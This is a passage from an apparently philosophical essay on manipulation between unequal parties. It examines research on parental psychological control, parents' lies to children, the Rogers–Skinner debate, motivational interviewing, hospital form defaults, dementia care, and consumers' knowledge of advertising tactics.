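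Zhu and colleagues report that several other meta-analyses reached a different result on age, finding stronger links between psychological control and children's problems in adolescence than in earlier childhood. This is possibly because adolescents need more independence, so the same treatment frustrates them more. If so, psychological control does more harm as the gap in capacity between parent and child gets smaller. But most of the studies measured psychological control and children's problems at the same time, so they do not show how much of the harm comes from the parents. Parents also turn to psychological control when a child is aggressive or withdrawn and ordinary discipline seems to have failed.

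Parents' motives for psychological control vary. Parents whose self-esteem depends on their children's achievements use more of it, and parents generally use more on days when they are distressed, which suggests that it often serves the parent. However, parents also become more controlling when they fear that their children will grow up in an economy with too few good jobs. A father who belittles his son's drawing to get him back to his mathematics may use the same words whether he is protecting his own pride or worrying about the boy's future.

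### The dispute about culture

Some psychologists think these findings reflect Western values. They argue that children in societies that put family obligations first may take a guilt trip as a sign of concern. One study that Zhu and colleagues cite found that Indian children whose parents used guilt to strengthen family ties had higher self-esteem, while American children whose parents did so had lower self-esteem.

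Other researchers think the harm is universal. Bradshaw and colleagues found similar harm across regions and in both more and less individualist countries. A 2022 meta-analysis even found that mothers' psychological control was more strongly related to depression and anxiety in collectivist cultures than in individualist ones.

The two sides may partly be describing different behavior. Barber's eight statements leave out guilt and focus on hostile treatment, which probably hurts children anywhere. *Developing and validating a multidimensional Chinese Parental Psychological Control Scale* discusses a proposal to separate harsh psychological control, such as personal attacks, from "relational induction", which includes guilt, shaming and love withdrawal. In Chinese families, relational induction might do less harm because it teaches children how others see them.

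*Types of parental psychological control* (2021) supports only part of that proposal. It surveyed 642 Chinese adolescents, initially about twelve years old, four times during their first two years of junior high school. Harsh control, love withdrawal and unfavorable comparisons with other children generally had negative effects on the adolescents' well-being. Guilt about family relationships and talk of shame shared by the whole family did not. Love withdrawal therefore seems to belong with the harsh methods even in China.

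It may also matter what the parent wants the child to feel guilty about. In *Perceived Social Change, Parental Control, and Family Relations*, mothers in Beijing, Hong Kong and Los Angeles rated whether they tell a child to feel guilty for not meeting their expectations. A girl who comes fourth in a piano competition has failed to meet her mother's expectations but has wronged nobody. A questionnaire that combines every kind of guilt into one score can't distinguish her case from that of the boy whose mother sighed because he had hit his sister.

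### Children's verdicts on a mother

The psychologist Charles Helwig, of the University of Toronto, asked young people directly. Bower, in *Morality Play*, an article for Science News, describes interviews with 384 children, teenagers and young adults from Toronto, the Chinese city of Nanjing and a farming village in Shandong Province. They heard about a boy called Xiaoming, who hits another child in a park and knocks him down to get his ball. Xiaoming's mother sees it all, and the story continues in four ways:

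- She reasons with him, asking him to remember how it felt when someone hit him and to imagine how the other boy feels.
- She says that hitting is shameful and asks why he can't behave as well as his friends.
- She says that he has embarrassed her and made the family look bad.
- She says that she loves him less when he misbehaves, and tells him to go away.

Starting between ages seven and ten, participants in all three places rated reasoning as very good. Children generally accepted shaming but grew more critical of it during adolescence. Many condemned the threat to withdraw love, especially after age ten. A ten-year-old from the village predicted that Xiaoming would cry in a corner and suspect that his mother didn't really care about him.

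The participants also thought that threatening to withdraw love would change Xiaoming's behavior as effectively as reasoning would. They accepted the mother's aim of stopping Xiaoming from hitting people but objected to her method, as someone accusing her of manipulation would.

Helwig's team published results for 288 children aged 7 to 14 in *Judgments and Reasoning About Parental Discipline Involving Induction and Psychological Control*. Children in every location studied preferred reasoning and criticized love withdrawal. The older they were, the more they thought that shaming and love withdrawal damage a child's sense of worth. The sample probably overlaps with the earlier study's, so this isn't independent confirmation.

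These results count against the conceptual reading of the parity premise for gaps like the one between a mother and a ten-year-old. The weaker party can tell reasoning from pressure and object to pressure even when it works. But the interviewers did not ask whether the mother was manipulating her son. Some children may have condemned her because telling a small boy to go away is cruel, even if she wants nothing from him. None of the four endings used guilt about the other boy's injury to pressure her son, so we can't tell from the interviews how children judge guilt trips.

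The agreement between countries is some evidence against the reliability interpretation, particularly because the children's experiences differed. Chinese children said their parents most often disciplined them by comparing them unfavorably with others, while Canadian children said their parents mostly reasoned with them. Shinobu Kitayama, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, doubts that such studies reveal a shared morality. He accepts that Chinese children understand autonomy but thinks collective values still dominate their lives.

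Families agree much less about what happens at home. In *Transactional associations of child irritability and anxiety with parent psychological control*, Taiwanese parents and their children separately rated how often the parents withdrew love or induced guilt. Their answers correlated at only 0.24 to 0.27, and parents rated themselves lower than their children did. A father may think he went quiet because he was tired, while his son thinks the silence was a punishment. The two might apply the same standard, and both condemn Xiaoming's mother, while disagreeing about what the father did.

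### Matters that children claim for themselves

Children's view of a parent's influence also depends on the subject. Elliot Turiel, Judith Smetana and other developmental psychologists sort these subjects into domains. Moral matters concern harm and fairness, conventional matters concern social rules, and personal matters are those a child considers her own business, such as clothes and friends. Helwig says children often accept parents' restrictions on moral and conventional matters, if only grudgingly, but resist restrictions on personal ones.

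Bower describes a study of 95 Japanese children aged 6 to 12, who heard stories about conflicts between parents and children. They thought that a parent should respect a child's wishes about which shoes to buy or when to play with friends. Most also accepted that a parent may order a child to return money found on the street to its owner. Parent and child are just as unequal in both kinds of story, so the difference is in what the decision is about.

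Families often disagree about which domain a decision belongs to. In interviews, 85 Chinese eighth-graders and their mothers described recent arguments, many of them about whether chores came before seeing friends. Most of the children thought that how to fit in both was up to them. Their mothers complained of disobedience and worried about schoolwork.

Children also claim more say over their own lives as they get older. Helwig and his colleagues asked 160 Chinese teenagers, half of them 13 and half 17, about conflicts such as one between a boy who wants to leave school for a job and his parents, who object. The teenagers often sided with the young person, and the 17-year-olds did so more. American teenagers in Turiel's research went further, with most saying they would be justified in lying to parents who told them to avoid friends of another race or forbade them to date a particular person.

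Under the authority principle, this means that a parent's permission to influence a child depends on the issue as well as the child's age. A mother may have a lot of authority over whether her nine-year-old returns a stolen bicycle but very little over whom he likes. If she makes him feel guilty until he drops a friend she finds boring, being his mother does little to justify it, even though he is still a child.

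### Lies that parents tell but do not approve of

Turiel's teenagers were judging lies told to parents. Parents' lies to their children are also very common. In *Instrumental Lying by Parents in the U.S. and China*, Heyman, Hsu and colleagues (2013) gave 114 American and 85 Chinese parents a list of 16 lies meant to influence a child's behavior. They asked whether the parents had ever told their children something similar and how acceptable each lie was, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Of the parents, 84% of the Americans and 98% of the Chinese said they had told their children something similar to at least one of the lies. The table gives some of the lies, with a belief about Santa Claus that the researchers included for comparison.

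| What the parent says | U.S. | China |
|---|---|---|
| "I will leave you here" (with no intention of doing it) | 67.5% | 77.9% |
| There are no more sweets in the house | 57.5% | 42.9% |
| We will come back for the toy another time | 47.8% | 61.6% |
| A kidnapper will come if you don't follow me | 17.5% | 67.4% |
| I will call the police if you misbehave | 13.4% | 47.7% |
| You will grow up short if you don't finish your food | 9.9% | 60.7% |
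| Santa Claus will bring your present | 87.6% | 44.1% |

Parents generally disapproved of lies meant to influence children's behavior, rating them 2.0 on average in the United States and 2.3 in China, both below the middle of the scale. They rated untrue statements about Santa Claus, the tooth fairy and similar characters higher, at 3.0 and 2.6. Several American parents did not consider those statements lies, because they thought such characters were good for children.

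The low ratings are a problem for the moral reading of the parity premise. If a large gap cancelled the presumption against manipulation, parents would have little reason to give low ratings to lies told to small children. One American parent described such lies as a last resort: "If I could get them to do what I'm asking another way, I would." She would have preferred an honest method, as someone would if the lie were wrong but outweighed by other considerations. But another parent was content to lie about what a shop sells, because it saved time and did no harm. Others lied when they thought the truth, for instance about the family budget, would be too hard for the child to understand, which is the only one of these reasons based on the child's limited capacity.

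Chinese parents were more accepting of parents' lies than American parents were, but harsher about children's lies, such as blaming the cat for eating the cookies. Some described well-meant lies as a way to keep a child from going astray. This resembles the authority principle, under which a parent's role permits something that a child's role does not. The anthropologist Penelope Brown observed Tzeltal-speaking Mayan farmers in southern Mexico who tolerated such lies for a different reason. *Exposure to Parenting by Lying in Childhood* gives the example of farmers who told children about rabid animals to stop them from wandering off. The farmers saw no moral problem because they expected everyone to lie at times out of self-interest. That reason also covers lies between adults, so it does not depend on a child's weakness.

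The samples came mostly through schools, and the American one was 80% female and much better educated, so the comparison between countries is rough. Asking whether parents have ever lied also doesn't measure how often they lie. *Parenting by Lying* (Setoh, Low and colleagues, 2023) mentions research in which 90% of young American adults said their parents had lied to them, but only 5% said their parents had lied often.

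### Why recalled lies cannot show harm

According to *When Honesty Meets Modesty*, four-year-olds can reliably tell lying from telling the truth, and they distrust people who have deceived others before. Several researchers have therefore asked whether parents' lies do lasting damage. The first such study, published in 2017, found that women who remembered more lies from their parents also lied more to them and had more psychological problems.

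Setoh, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Parenting by lying in childhood is associated with negative developmental outcomes*, repeated the work with 377 young adults in Singapore, about half of them men. Participants read a similar list of 16 lies and remembered hearing about six from their parents, on average. The number they remembered correlated at 0.18 with how much they now lied to their parents, 0.19 with aggression and rule-breaking, and 0.12 with psychopathic traits. The correlation with anxiety, depression and withdrawal was 0.09, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Differences in remembered lies accounted for less than 4% of the variation in aggression and rule-breaking.

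The lies may not be the cause of even these weak correlations. Suppose a mother told both her daughters that the police would come for naughty girls. One daughter gets on well with her and has forgotten it, while the other has quarreled with her for years and remembers it. The second would report being lied to more as a child and having more problems now, although both heard the same things.

Even if people remember their parents' lies accurately, those lies may not have caused their later difficulties. A restless, defiant child may hear more false threats in the supermarket and grow into a restless, defiant adult whatever his parents say. Setoh and colleagues point out in their 2023 review that parents who lie a lot may also have little self-control, which may be what harms their children. The questionnaire counts the kinds of lies parents told, not how often they told them, and gives a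 threat about kidnappers the same weight as a fib about candy.

Setoh and Zhao's team used a statistical model in which parents' lies lead children to lie to their parents, which leads to other problems. The model fitted the data fairly well, but the researchers assumed the direction of causation. The same correlations could arise if unhappy young people lie more to their parents and remember childhood more bitterly.

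In one study, researchers asked 11- and 12-year-olds and their parents about lies the parents were telling at the time, and their answers were consistent. Faulty memory is less of a concern here, but temperament or parents' other failings could still explain the results. In an experiment, an adult lied to some children before a game, and the 5- to 7-year-olds who had been lied to were more likely to lie about having cheated. The adult's lie probably caused this, but the adult was a stranger and the effect was immediate. A trial that helped some parents to lie less and followed their children for years would give a much better answer.

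### The same distraction at two and fifteen

A lie can be manipulative without doing lasting harm, and so can a distraction that involves no lie. Suppose a two-year-old boy is reaching for a hot oven door. His father rolls a ball across the floor, and the boy chases it and forgets the oven. The boy's fifteen-year-old sister wants to change schools. Whenever she brings it up, their father asks about her band, which she can never resist discussing, until the application deadline has passed.

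Both times the father distracts a child from what they want by offering something more interesting. Most people would probably find the ball acceptable but object to the questions about the band. The children differ in age, and so in the size of the gap between them and their father, but they also differ in how much say they have in the matter.

The father's motive doesn't explain the different verdicts. Even if he sincerely believes that his daughter's present school is better for her, she would still have a complaint, though a milder one than if he only wanted to avoid driving her to the new one. In the boy's case, few people would mind if the father were thinking mainly of the cost of a new oven door.

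The size of the gap between parent and child explains less about these judgments than it seems to. If the girl is about to tease her brother about his haircut and her father distracts her by asking about the band, hardly anyone would object, although she is as old and as clever as she was in the dispute about schools. Many parents would be uncomfortable, however, if the father rolled the ball so that a great-uncle could kiss the boy, who has been backing away from him, even though the boy understands no more than he did at the oven. Whether to be kissed is a personal matter, and even a two-year-old seems to have some right to decide it.

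The child's claim to make the decision therefore explains these cases best. Some evidence about parents supports this. Setoh and colleagues cite research in which parents approved less of lies meant to prevent risky behavior as children got older, because they wanted the children to learn to make such decisions on their own. But a child's age affects the gap between parent and child, the child's claim to decide, and the chance that an honest explanation will work. An experiment would have to vary these separately, for instance with stories about a teenager who wants to choose her own coat but who, because of an intellectual disability, has the understanding of a much younger child.

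Children gain a claim to decide as they become able to understand, so a defender of the moral reading could reply that the gap still matters. That reply is partly right. The boy has no say about the oven because he can't yet grasp what a burn is. But, as with Gorin's exception, the father's ability doesn't matter. If he took a course in child psychology and became twice as good at distracting his daughter, the gap in skill between them would grow, but she would have as much right as before to a say in where she goes to school.

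## Professional debates, codes and trials in clinical care

Therapists spend years on courses of that kind and few of their clients have taken any, so the gap between them is mostly one of skill. Psychologists have argued in print since at least the 1950s about when using this skill becomes manipulation. Their conclusions deserve some weight because they knew the techniques well and had time to reconsider. But almost all of them belonged to the more powerful side, and some conclusions would have served their interests better than others.

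### Rogers and Skinner on control

On September 4, 1956, the prominent American psychologists B. F. Skinner and Carl Rogers debated the control of human behavior at their profession's annual meeting in Chicago. Skinner was a behaviorist, who explained people's behavior by the rewards and punishments around them. Rogers had developed client-centered therapy, in which the therapist tries to understand clients and lets them find their own direction. The journal *Science* published the exchange that November as *Some Issues Concerning the Control of Human Behavior*.

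According to Dooley's *Kuhn and Psychology*, both men accepted that psychologists could control people but disagreed about whether they should. Skinner pointed out that most people condemn coercion and compulsion but permit inducement and persuasion. He thought all four were forms of control that differed only in how well they worked or how noticeable they were. He argued that people accept the weaker or less noticeable methods because these preserve an illusion of choice.

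That explanation doesn't match what people accept. People don't mind the railway clerk, whose influence is open and almost certain to work. The readers in Niker and colleagues' study judged hidden pictures more manipulative than open text messages.

Skinner also thought that some kinds of control were better than others. In remarks that the B. F. Skinner Foundation quotes from *Cumulative Record*, he called the dangers of control "very real" and urged people to resist "any tyrannical use of science for immediate, selfish purposes". He had given up the idea of free will, which Byrnes thinks the everyday concept of manipulation depends on, but he could still distinguish influence that serves a person from influence that exploits him, which is close to the interest principle. He also worried that people would refuse to control others even when it would help, because they were afraid of criticism.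 A nurse may be making this mistake if she never presses a diabetic patient to check his feet in case she seems bossy.

Rogers had two replies. The first was that people can't use a science to decide its purpose. Psychologists can compare ways of controlling people, but they can't show that anyone ought to be controlled, just as engineering can show how to build a bridge but not whether to build one. The second came from his experience of therapy. He said that clients become submissive, defensive and rigid when their therapists control them, and freer, more open and more creative when their therapists refuse to. This turns the growth principle into a testable prediction.

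Rogers admitted that behavior, in scientific study, is best understood as the result of earlier causes, but he thought the experience of responsible choice was an equally prominent fact. Skinner answered that when a therapist gives up control, it passes to other forces in the client's world, not to the client's "self". For example, a woman whose therapist won't advise her about her marriage may still get advice from her mother. Skinner may be right about that, but the influence of others doesn't justify a therapist in steering her, just as the risk of other thieves doesn't justify a bank clerk in stealing a customer's money.

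Dooley thinks the two men were arguing past each other, since each accepted the other's observations only after redescribing them. Skinner described what Rogers called a free choice as behavior whose causes nobody had found yet. He also looked for the hidden rewards that had made therapists nondirective, and mentioned these therapists alongside rich men who give away their wealth. Still, neither man had any sympathy for despots. Their agreement is only weak evidence against the reliability reading of the parity premise, because despotism is an easy case to agree on.

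### Whether Rogers steered his own clients

Rogers acknowledged that therapists influence their clients. In *Implications of Recent Advances in Prediction and Control of Behavior*, a paper from about 1955, he listed effects that psychologists could already produce, including conformity in groups, sales of instant coffee and changes in therapy clients. He wrote that if a therapist is genuine, accepts the client as a person of worth and understands how the client sees the world, the client will predictably become more realistic about himself, more confident and more self-directing. He suspected that the interrogators who prepared prisoners for show trials in Russia used many of the same principles in reverse, to break a person's confidence and make him dependent, but he knew of no objective research that had verified this.

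Rogers cared about whether an influence made people suggestible or independent, and he did not think it was manipulative just because its effects were predictable. He cited an experiment by Richard Crutchfield in which a group's opinion, even when plainly false, strongly influenced about a third of people's answers. Those who went along tended to be anxious, rigid and respectful of authority, while those who did not were more confident and natural. Rogers noticed that the independent people resembled those with democratic parents, accepting teachers or warm therapists. This is weak evidence that such treatment makes people independent, since a confident child may also be easier to raise democratically.

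Thirty years later, Rogers (1986) said in *Client centered therapy* that the conditions for growth were the same for parent and child, teacher and student, leader and group, and administrator and staff. If he was right, one standard can apply to all of these pairs, even though the gap in ability differs a great deal among them.

In 1966, Charles Truax, a former student of Carl Rogers, reported that Rogers selectively reinforced what clients said, meaning that he responded to some kinds of statements in ways that made them more frequent. A therapist who murmurs warmly when a client mentions her feelings, but only nods when she mentions the traffic, will probably hear more about feelings.

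Laboratory work had already made the finding plausible. *The Therapist as Conditioned Stimulus* reports that experimenters in the 1950s and 1960s changed what people talked about just by saying "hm-hm" at chosen moments, and that critics used this to argue that Rogers's therapy was directive too. In *The Control Of The Content Of Conversation*, the experimenter chatted with someone for ten minutes and counted the statements of opinion. For the next ten minutes, he either agreed with each opinion or paraphrased it, much as client-centered therapists routinely do when they paraphrase what clients say. With some groups, he then withdrew all such responses.

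Truax's finding supports Skinner's view that a nondirective therapist still has control. It doesn't show that Rogers manipulated anyone, because most definitions of manipulation require the persuader to aim at the effect, and Rogers may have warmed to some remarks without choosing to. A therapist who has read Truax, however, knows that her murmurs influence what clients say, and she can't easily stop murmuring. She can still tell her clients that she is likely to show more interest when they talk about feelings, and most would probably not resent it.

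Other psychologists focused more on the whole relationship than on particular responses. Kelman (1965), in *Manipulation of human behavior*, called manipulation an ethical dilemma for the social scientist. He also analyzed the ethics of social research in terms of the power held by scientists and by those who sponsor or use their research. This inequality is different from the four gaps, since an official who pays for a study of how to keep tenants from complaining may be no cleverer than the tenants and no better at persuading them.

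Sidney Jourard objected to behaviorist techniques in therapy because they might harm the whole person and the therapist as well. He believed a loving, honest and spontaneous relationship was the essential factor. His view is hard to teach, because a therapist who learns to be spontaneous because it gets results has started to resemble one who rehearses her hesitations.

### Asking for the client's own reasons

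The dispute between Rogers and Skinner also arises within a single method, motivational interviewing, a style of counseling for people who are unsure about changing something, such as their drinking. Its founder, the psychologist William Miller, began running trials of behavior therapy for alcohol problems in New Mexico in the 1970s. He trained his students in both behavior therapy and empathic listening, and their supervisors rated the listening on a scale from Rogers's research group. Doctors, nurses, social workers and dentists now use motivational interviewing too.

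A conversation about drinking might go like this:

1. The counselor listens, avoids putting pressure on the client and settles with him on a topic.
2. She asks how important it is to him to drink less, on a scale from zero to ten.
3. If he says five, she asks why he did not choose a three or a four.
4. She then asks what it would take to get him to a six or a seven.
5. She asks the same questions about how confident he is that he could do it.
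6. When he mentions reasons to change, she encourages him to say more. When he defends his drinking, she gently brings the conversation back to his reasons for change.
7. If he seems ready, they make a plan.

The third step matters most, because a client can hardly explain why he didn't choose a lower number without giving a reason to drink less. Asking "Why not a ten?" would have produced excuses instead. *Motivational Interviewing* explains that the method assumes people are more likely to accept and act on opinions they have voiced themselves.

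Practitioners call such statements "change talk" and statements in favor of carrying on "sustain talk." *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants’ Language* describes a system that sorts change talk into desire, ability, reasons, need, readiness and commitment. "I want to cut back" expresses desire, and "I'm going to lose my kids" gives a reason. Researchers also score the strength of each statement from −5 to +5.

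What a patient says next is closely connected to the question the therapist asks. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* analyzed 66 sessions with patients who had schizophrenia and more than 6,000 patient statements. When therapists asked about not taking medication, 58% of the replies were sustain talk and 8% were change talk. When they asked about both sides, 19% were sustain talk and 36% were change talk. When therapists praised patients or stressed that the choice was theirs, nine in ten replies were neutral.

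*The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability* found a similar pattern in clients being treated for substance use. Questions and reflections about change drew change talk, while the other statements the method recommends were followed by it about as often as expected by chance (44 times, against about 43). The technique therefore still seems to direct the conversation when a client has lower capacity. But neither study assigned the questions at random. A therapist may ask about missed tablets because the patient has just said that he threw them away, so the question and the reply may have the same cause.

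A critic could call this manipulation, because the counselor has decided what the client should conclude and gets him to argue for it himself, so that the conclusion feels like his own. Cohen might say that she is operating him like a machine. *Toward systematic integration between self-determination theory and motivational interviewing* raises another objection, that change talk need not reflect a willing decision. A smoker may say that he needs to stop because he feels guilty about his health. A counselor who measured her success by the amount of change talk could therefore improve her score by shaming her clients.

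Defenders have a good answer to the first charge, at least when the client asked for help. The reasons are the client's own, they bear on the choice, and nobody has told him anything false. The counselor does dwell on one side, like the adviser who kept a figure from the widow. But the widow had never heard that figure, while the client already knows what he enjoys about drinking and can remember it after the session.

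They might add that critics often have some other method in mind. People had confused motivational interviewing with so many other approaches that its founders published *Ten things that motivational interviewing is not* (2009).

The method also does fairly well under the disclosure principle. A counselor could say at the start, "I'm going to ask you mostly about why you might want to change," and the questions would probably still work. She could not fully explain how the method works, because clinicians tested it in many trials before they understood it. Miller and Rose (2009), in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, were still trying to establish how it changes behavior. But a persuader can be honest about her aim and her questions without fully understanding why they work.

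The defense is much weaker when the client has not asked to be steered toward a particular choice. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to give her brother a kidney, and a transplant nurse asks how important it is to her, from zero to ten. She says five. The nurse then asks, "Why not a three?", which prompts her to give reasons for having an operation that she doesn't need and her brother does. Even if the nurse is no more skilled than the alcohol counselor and the woman is as capable as the drinker, the objection remains that she wanted help in deciding and the nurse is steering her toward a choice the nurse has already made.

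### Telling a client to keep the symptom

In a paradoxical instruction, the therapist tells the client to produce the symptom that he wants to lose. Insomnia is a simple example:

1. A man who sleeps badly goes to bed worrying that he will lie awake, and tries hard to fall asleep.
2. The effort and the worry keep him alert.
3. His therapist tells him to lie in the dark with his eyes open and stay awake for as long as he can.
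4. He stops trying to sleep, so he has nothing to fail at. The worry fades, and he may drop off.

The instruction doesn't need to be a trick, though it sounds like one. The therapist can explain every step in advance, and the man can follow the instruction because he understands it.

A different version relies on defiance. A fifteen-year-old boy rejects whatever adults suggest and quarrels with his stepfather every evening. The therapist tells him gravely that he is not ready to stop and should start at least one quarrel a night. She expects him to keep the peace to prove her wrong. If she told him what she expected, he would probably go back to quarreling.

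Both well-meaning therapists prescribe the symptom, but the charge of manipulation is far more serious in the boy's case. His therapist says something she doesn't believe and relies on his contrariness, which has no bearing on whether he should quarrel. She could argue that honest advice had already failed, that a calmer home is good for him, and that he remains free to take her at her word. This may justify what she did, though it would still have been better to reach him honestly.

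A general warning that she sometimes uses techniques without announcing them would help if she gave it to the boy, but she may have given it only to his mother. The version that relies on his defiance is also risky in practice because he might obey.

### What professional guidance asks for

In *Social Influence*, Langone sets out guidelines that he believes are implicit in the ethical principles of psychologists and other mental health professionals. People who influence others should not try to alter someone's psychological identity without sufficient reason and that person's informed consent. They should not reduce the person's freedom, meaning the options available and the right to use them. They should give "paramount consideration" to the changes the person wants, respect the person's rationality, and avoid emotional manipulation.

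These rules combine several of the five principles. Requiring consent is a form of the authority principle, putting the person's goals first is close to the interest principle, and respecting rationality resembles the reasons principle. The insomniac's therapist satisfies all the rules, but the boy's therapist has trouble with the last rule and the transplant nurse with the third. None of the rules weakens as the therapist becomes more skilled. But the rules are Langone's interpretation of professional ethics, and the last one can't help define manipulation because it uses the word.

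In a newer branch of therapy, programs in the United States train people to look after clients who have taken psychedelic drugs. *A landscape analysis of psychedelic facilitation training in the US* found that, when these programs discussed particular models of therapy, they most often said that facilitators should be nondirective, and they frequently endorsed Rogers's approach. *The conceptual framework for the therapeutic approach used in phase 3 trials* describes a similar approach to treating trauma with MDMA. The therapist is active and may lead a breathing exercise if the participant asks for one, but does not direct the experience.

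A client in the middle of a drug session is probably less able than usual to weigh a suggestion, and trainers ask for restraint at that point rather than allowing more steering. This suggests they don't think a larger gap between the parties cancels the presumption against manipulation. Like Gorin in the case of the loan, they seem to think that others should wait when someone's incapacity will soon pass.

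Skinner would have doubted that facilitators' restraint achieves much. According to the MDMA framework, the participant's "inner healing intelligence" directs the session, but he would have asked how the drug, the room and the therapist's manner were influencing the participant. The training programs partly agree with him. They all teach that a person's state of mind and surroundings shape the experience, and a facilitator who never gives advice may still have chosen the room and the music.

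Professional guidance can show what clinicians agree on after reflection, including limits that make their work harder, but not what patients think. A profession may forbid something that patients would accept, or permit something that they would resent if they knew about it. Clinicians may also fail to notice when they are breaking their own rules. The Taiwanese parents who rated themselves as less manipulative than their children rated them may have been sincere, and so may a therapist who thinks she is only listening.

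### A form with the box already ticked

Clinicians influence patients through paperwork as well as conversation. An advance directive states what treatment a person would want if she became too ill to say. A hospital might print the form with a tick already beside "care that keeps me comfortable", so that patients who would rather have treatment to prolong their lives must cross it out. The ticked option is the default, meaning that it takes effect if the patient does nothing.

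The default is a nudge, and philosophers have not agreed on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The hospital has a weaker excuse than the surgeon because it could avoid setting a default by leaving both boxes empty.

The disclosure principle concerns whether a default would still influence patients once they were told about it. Researchers can test this with three forms, one with comfort pre-ticked, one with longer life pre-ticked and one left blank. After patients have chosen, the researchers tell them about the ticks and let them choose again. If the forms led to different first choices and many patients then changed their minds, disclosure would have undone the influence.

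A result in which hardly anyone changes their answer is harder to interpret. The patients may have had no settled preference, been tired, or already told their families. Telling patients about the tick after they choose is also a weaker test than telling them before, because by then they have a decision to defend. A woman might also keep her choice and still be justifiably angry that the hospital had tried to make it for her. Researchers would have to ask her what she thought of the tick, as well as whether she wanted to change her answer.

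Her anger would be easier to justify if the hospital had made comfort the default to save money, but the form would look the same if its staff had chosen that default because most of their patients wanted it.

### When the patient can't use the truth

All these methods assume the patient can understand an explanation. A patient with dementia may have partly or wholly lost that ability. Suppose a woman in a nursing home asks every afternoon when her husband, who died nine years ago, is coming. If the carer tells her he is dead, she grieves as though hearing it for the first time, and by the next day she has forgotten.

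The carer could say that he is at work, or she could ask what he was like, which may calm the woman without a lie. The lie seems acceptable by Levine's standard, since the woman can do nothing with the truth. Distracting her would still be better if it worked equally well, and a carer who never tried it would have a poor excuse for lying.

Now suppose the carer wants to finish her paperwork, so at half past six she tells the woman that her husband will come in the morning if she goes to bed at once. The woman's capacity has not changed since the afternoon, and she will remember this lie no better than the earlier one. Most people would probably still condemn it. The interest principle explains why. The case is difficult for the moral reading, because the gap is as large as it was when the lie seemed kind.

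The lie probably adds to the wrong of sending the woman to bed early, because it makes her want to go, though a defender of that reading could say that only the early bedtime is wrong. If she had said that she wasn't sleepy and the carer had firmly taken her to her room anyway, she would at least have known that someone was overruling her, and she could have complained to her daughter on the telephone.

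Dementia also doesn't remove every ability at once. The same woman may be unable to remember that she is a widow but still notice that people are humoring her, and find it humiliating. A rule that let staff lie to anyone with a diagnosis would ignore this. Staff would instead have to judge how well she understands each subject, and perhaps do so again in the evening if she tends to be more confused then.

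People in the early stages of dementia can still say which lies they would accept later, so the patients' own view is easier to obtain than it might seem. A man might write that his family may invent whatever they like about his dead brother but must never deceive him about money. His family could then apply the authority principle to a definite instruction. This would not settle every case, because he might instead have asked for the truth at all times and then, years later, weep whenever he hears it. His family would face the valet's problem of whether to serve him as he was when he wrote the instruction or as he is now.

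## Experiments and official findings on advertising

An advertiser usually knows much less about any one buyer than a family knows about an elderly relative, but it can show two versions of a page to thousands of people and keep the one that sells more. Most of those people are adults who can understand the decision, so the company's advantages are mainly knowledge and skill. The company is also open about wanting their money, whereas people expect a parent or therapist to act in the child's or patient's interest.

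### What buyers know about sellers

Buyers also learn from experience. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) objected that theories of persuasion had ignored what people know about persuaders. Their model covers knowledge of the persuader's goals and tactics, and of how to cope with those tactics. They treat buying and selling as a kind of game in which both sides pursue their own goals and the buyer has theories about how the seller plays.

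Suppose a man sees a closing-down sign in the window of a carpet shop and hurries in. Three years later the sign is still there, and he now thinks the shop put it up to hurry people like him. He may still buy a carpet, but he will compare prices first, so the shop has less of an advantage over him than it did before.

A follow-up study, *Persuasion Knowledge* (1995), compared the beliefs of ordinary people and consumer researchers about how television advertising influences its audience. The two groups shared many, but not all, basic beliefs. This suggests that the skill gap is smaller than one might expect, at least for general principles. But someone who knows that advertisers use attractive people to sell cars may still not think of it while looking at a car. The agency also knows which of two slogans sold more cars last month, and the buyer can't work that out from common sense.

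In experiments published in 1995, the marketing researcher Margaret Campbell examined when attention-getting advertisements make viewers infer manipulative intent, meaning that they think the advertiser is trying to persuade them unfairly. She linked this suspicion to how much viewers put into an advertisement compared with what they get out of it. For example, a commercial might follow a girl's search for her lost dog for twenty-five seconds before naming the product. A viewer may feel that the story told her something useful if the product is a tracking collar, but if it is a bank loan, the viewer has given the same attention and sympathy for nothing and is more likely to feel used.

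That balance is close to the interest principle, with the viewer's time and feelings counted as part of what she gives up. It doesn't depend on whether the advertiser is cleverer than she is. However, a study of suspicion can't show how often advertisers manipulate people, because people may not suspect the most skillful manipulation.

Ordinary people asked for examples of manipulation most often name marketing, but the marketing researchers Mathew Isaac and Kent Grayson found that customers don't object to all of it. According to Kellogg Insight's *How to make ads that even savvy customers trust*, customers consider some tactics inherently manipulative and others legitimate and informative. A company worried about skepticism would do better to mention a high rating from *Consumer Reports*, an independent product tester, than to remind people that a sale ends soon. *Beyond Skepticism* reports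 four studies in which people could even find a message more credible when they drew on their knowledge of persuasion tactics.

These results fit the reasons principle. A good rating from an independent tester is a reason to think a washing machine is worth buying, while a deadline mostly limits how long the buyer has to think. The results also count against the idea that every message from a skilled persuader looks like the operation of a machine, because buyers accept the rating even though they know the company chose it to sell washing machines.

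Persuasion knowledge can protect only people who realize that someone is trying to persuade them. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, say that the research has applied mainly to advertising in traditional media. They want it to cover content marketing, in which a company publishes material that people might read or watch for its own sake. A woman with a sore back who finds a helpful article about sleep may not notice that a mattress company wrote it, and so have no reason to use what she knows about persuasion.

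### Children and television commercials

*Report of the APA Task Force on Advertising and Children* (Wilcox, Kunkel and colleagues, 2004) presented the conclusions of six psychologists working for the American Psychological Association (APA). According to Holmes (2005), they found that children under eight cannot yet understand the persuasive intent of television advertising. Kunkel said that younger children therefore tend to take commercial claims as "accurate and truthful information". The report called for a ban on television advertising to children under eight, according to the Canadian Psychological Association.

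Age eight is only a rough boundary. The Advertising Association's *Children and commercial communications* (2014) describes research by Oates, Blades and Gunter at Sheffield University on how children talk about commercials. None of the 6-year-olds talked about commercials as attempts to persuade people, but a quarter of the 8-year-olds and a third of the 10-year-olds did. Some of the others may have understood more than they said. Even children who understand what a commercial is for can't necessarily resist it. Two-year-olds can already match a familiar character to the product it endorses, so a cartoon rabbit on a cereal box can advertise the cereal to children years before they can ask why it is there.

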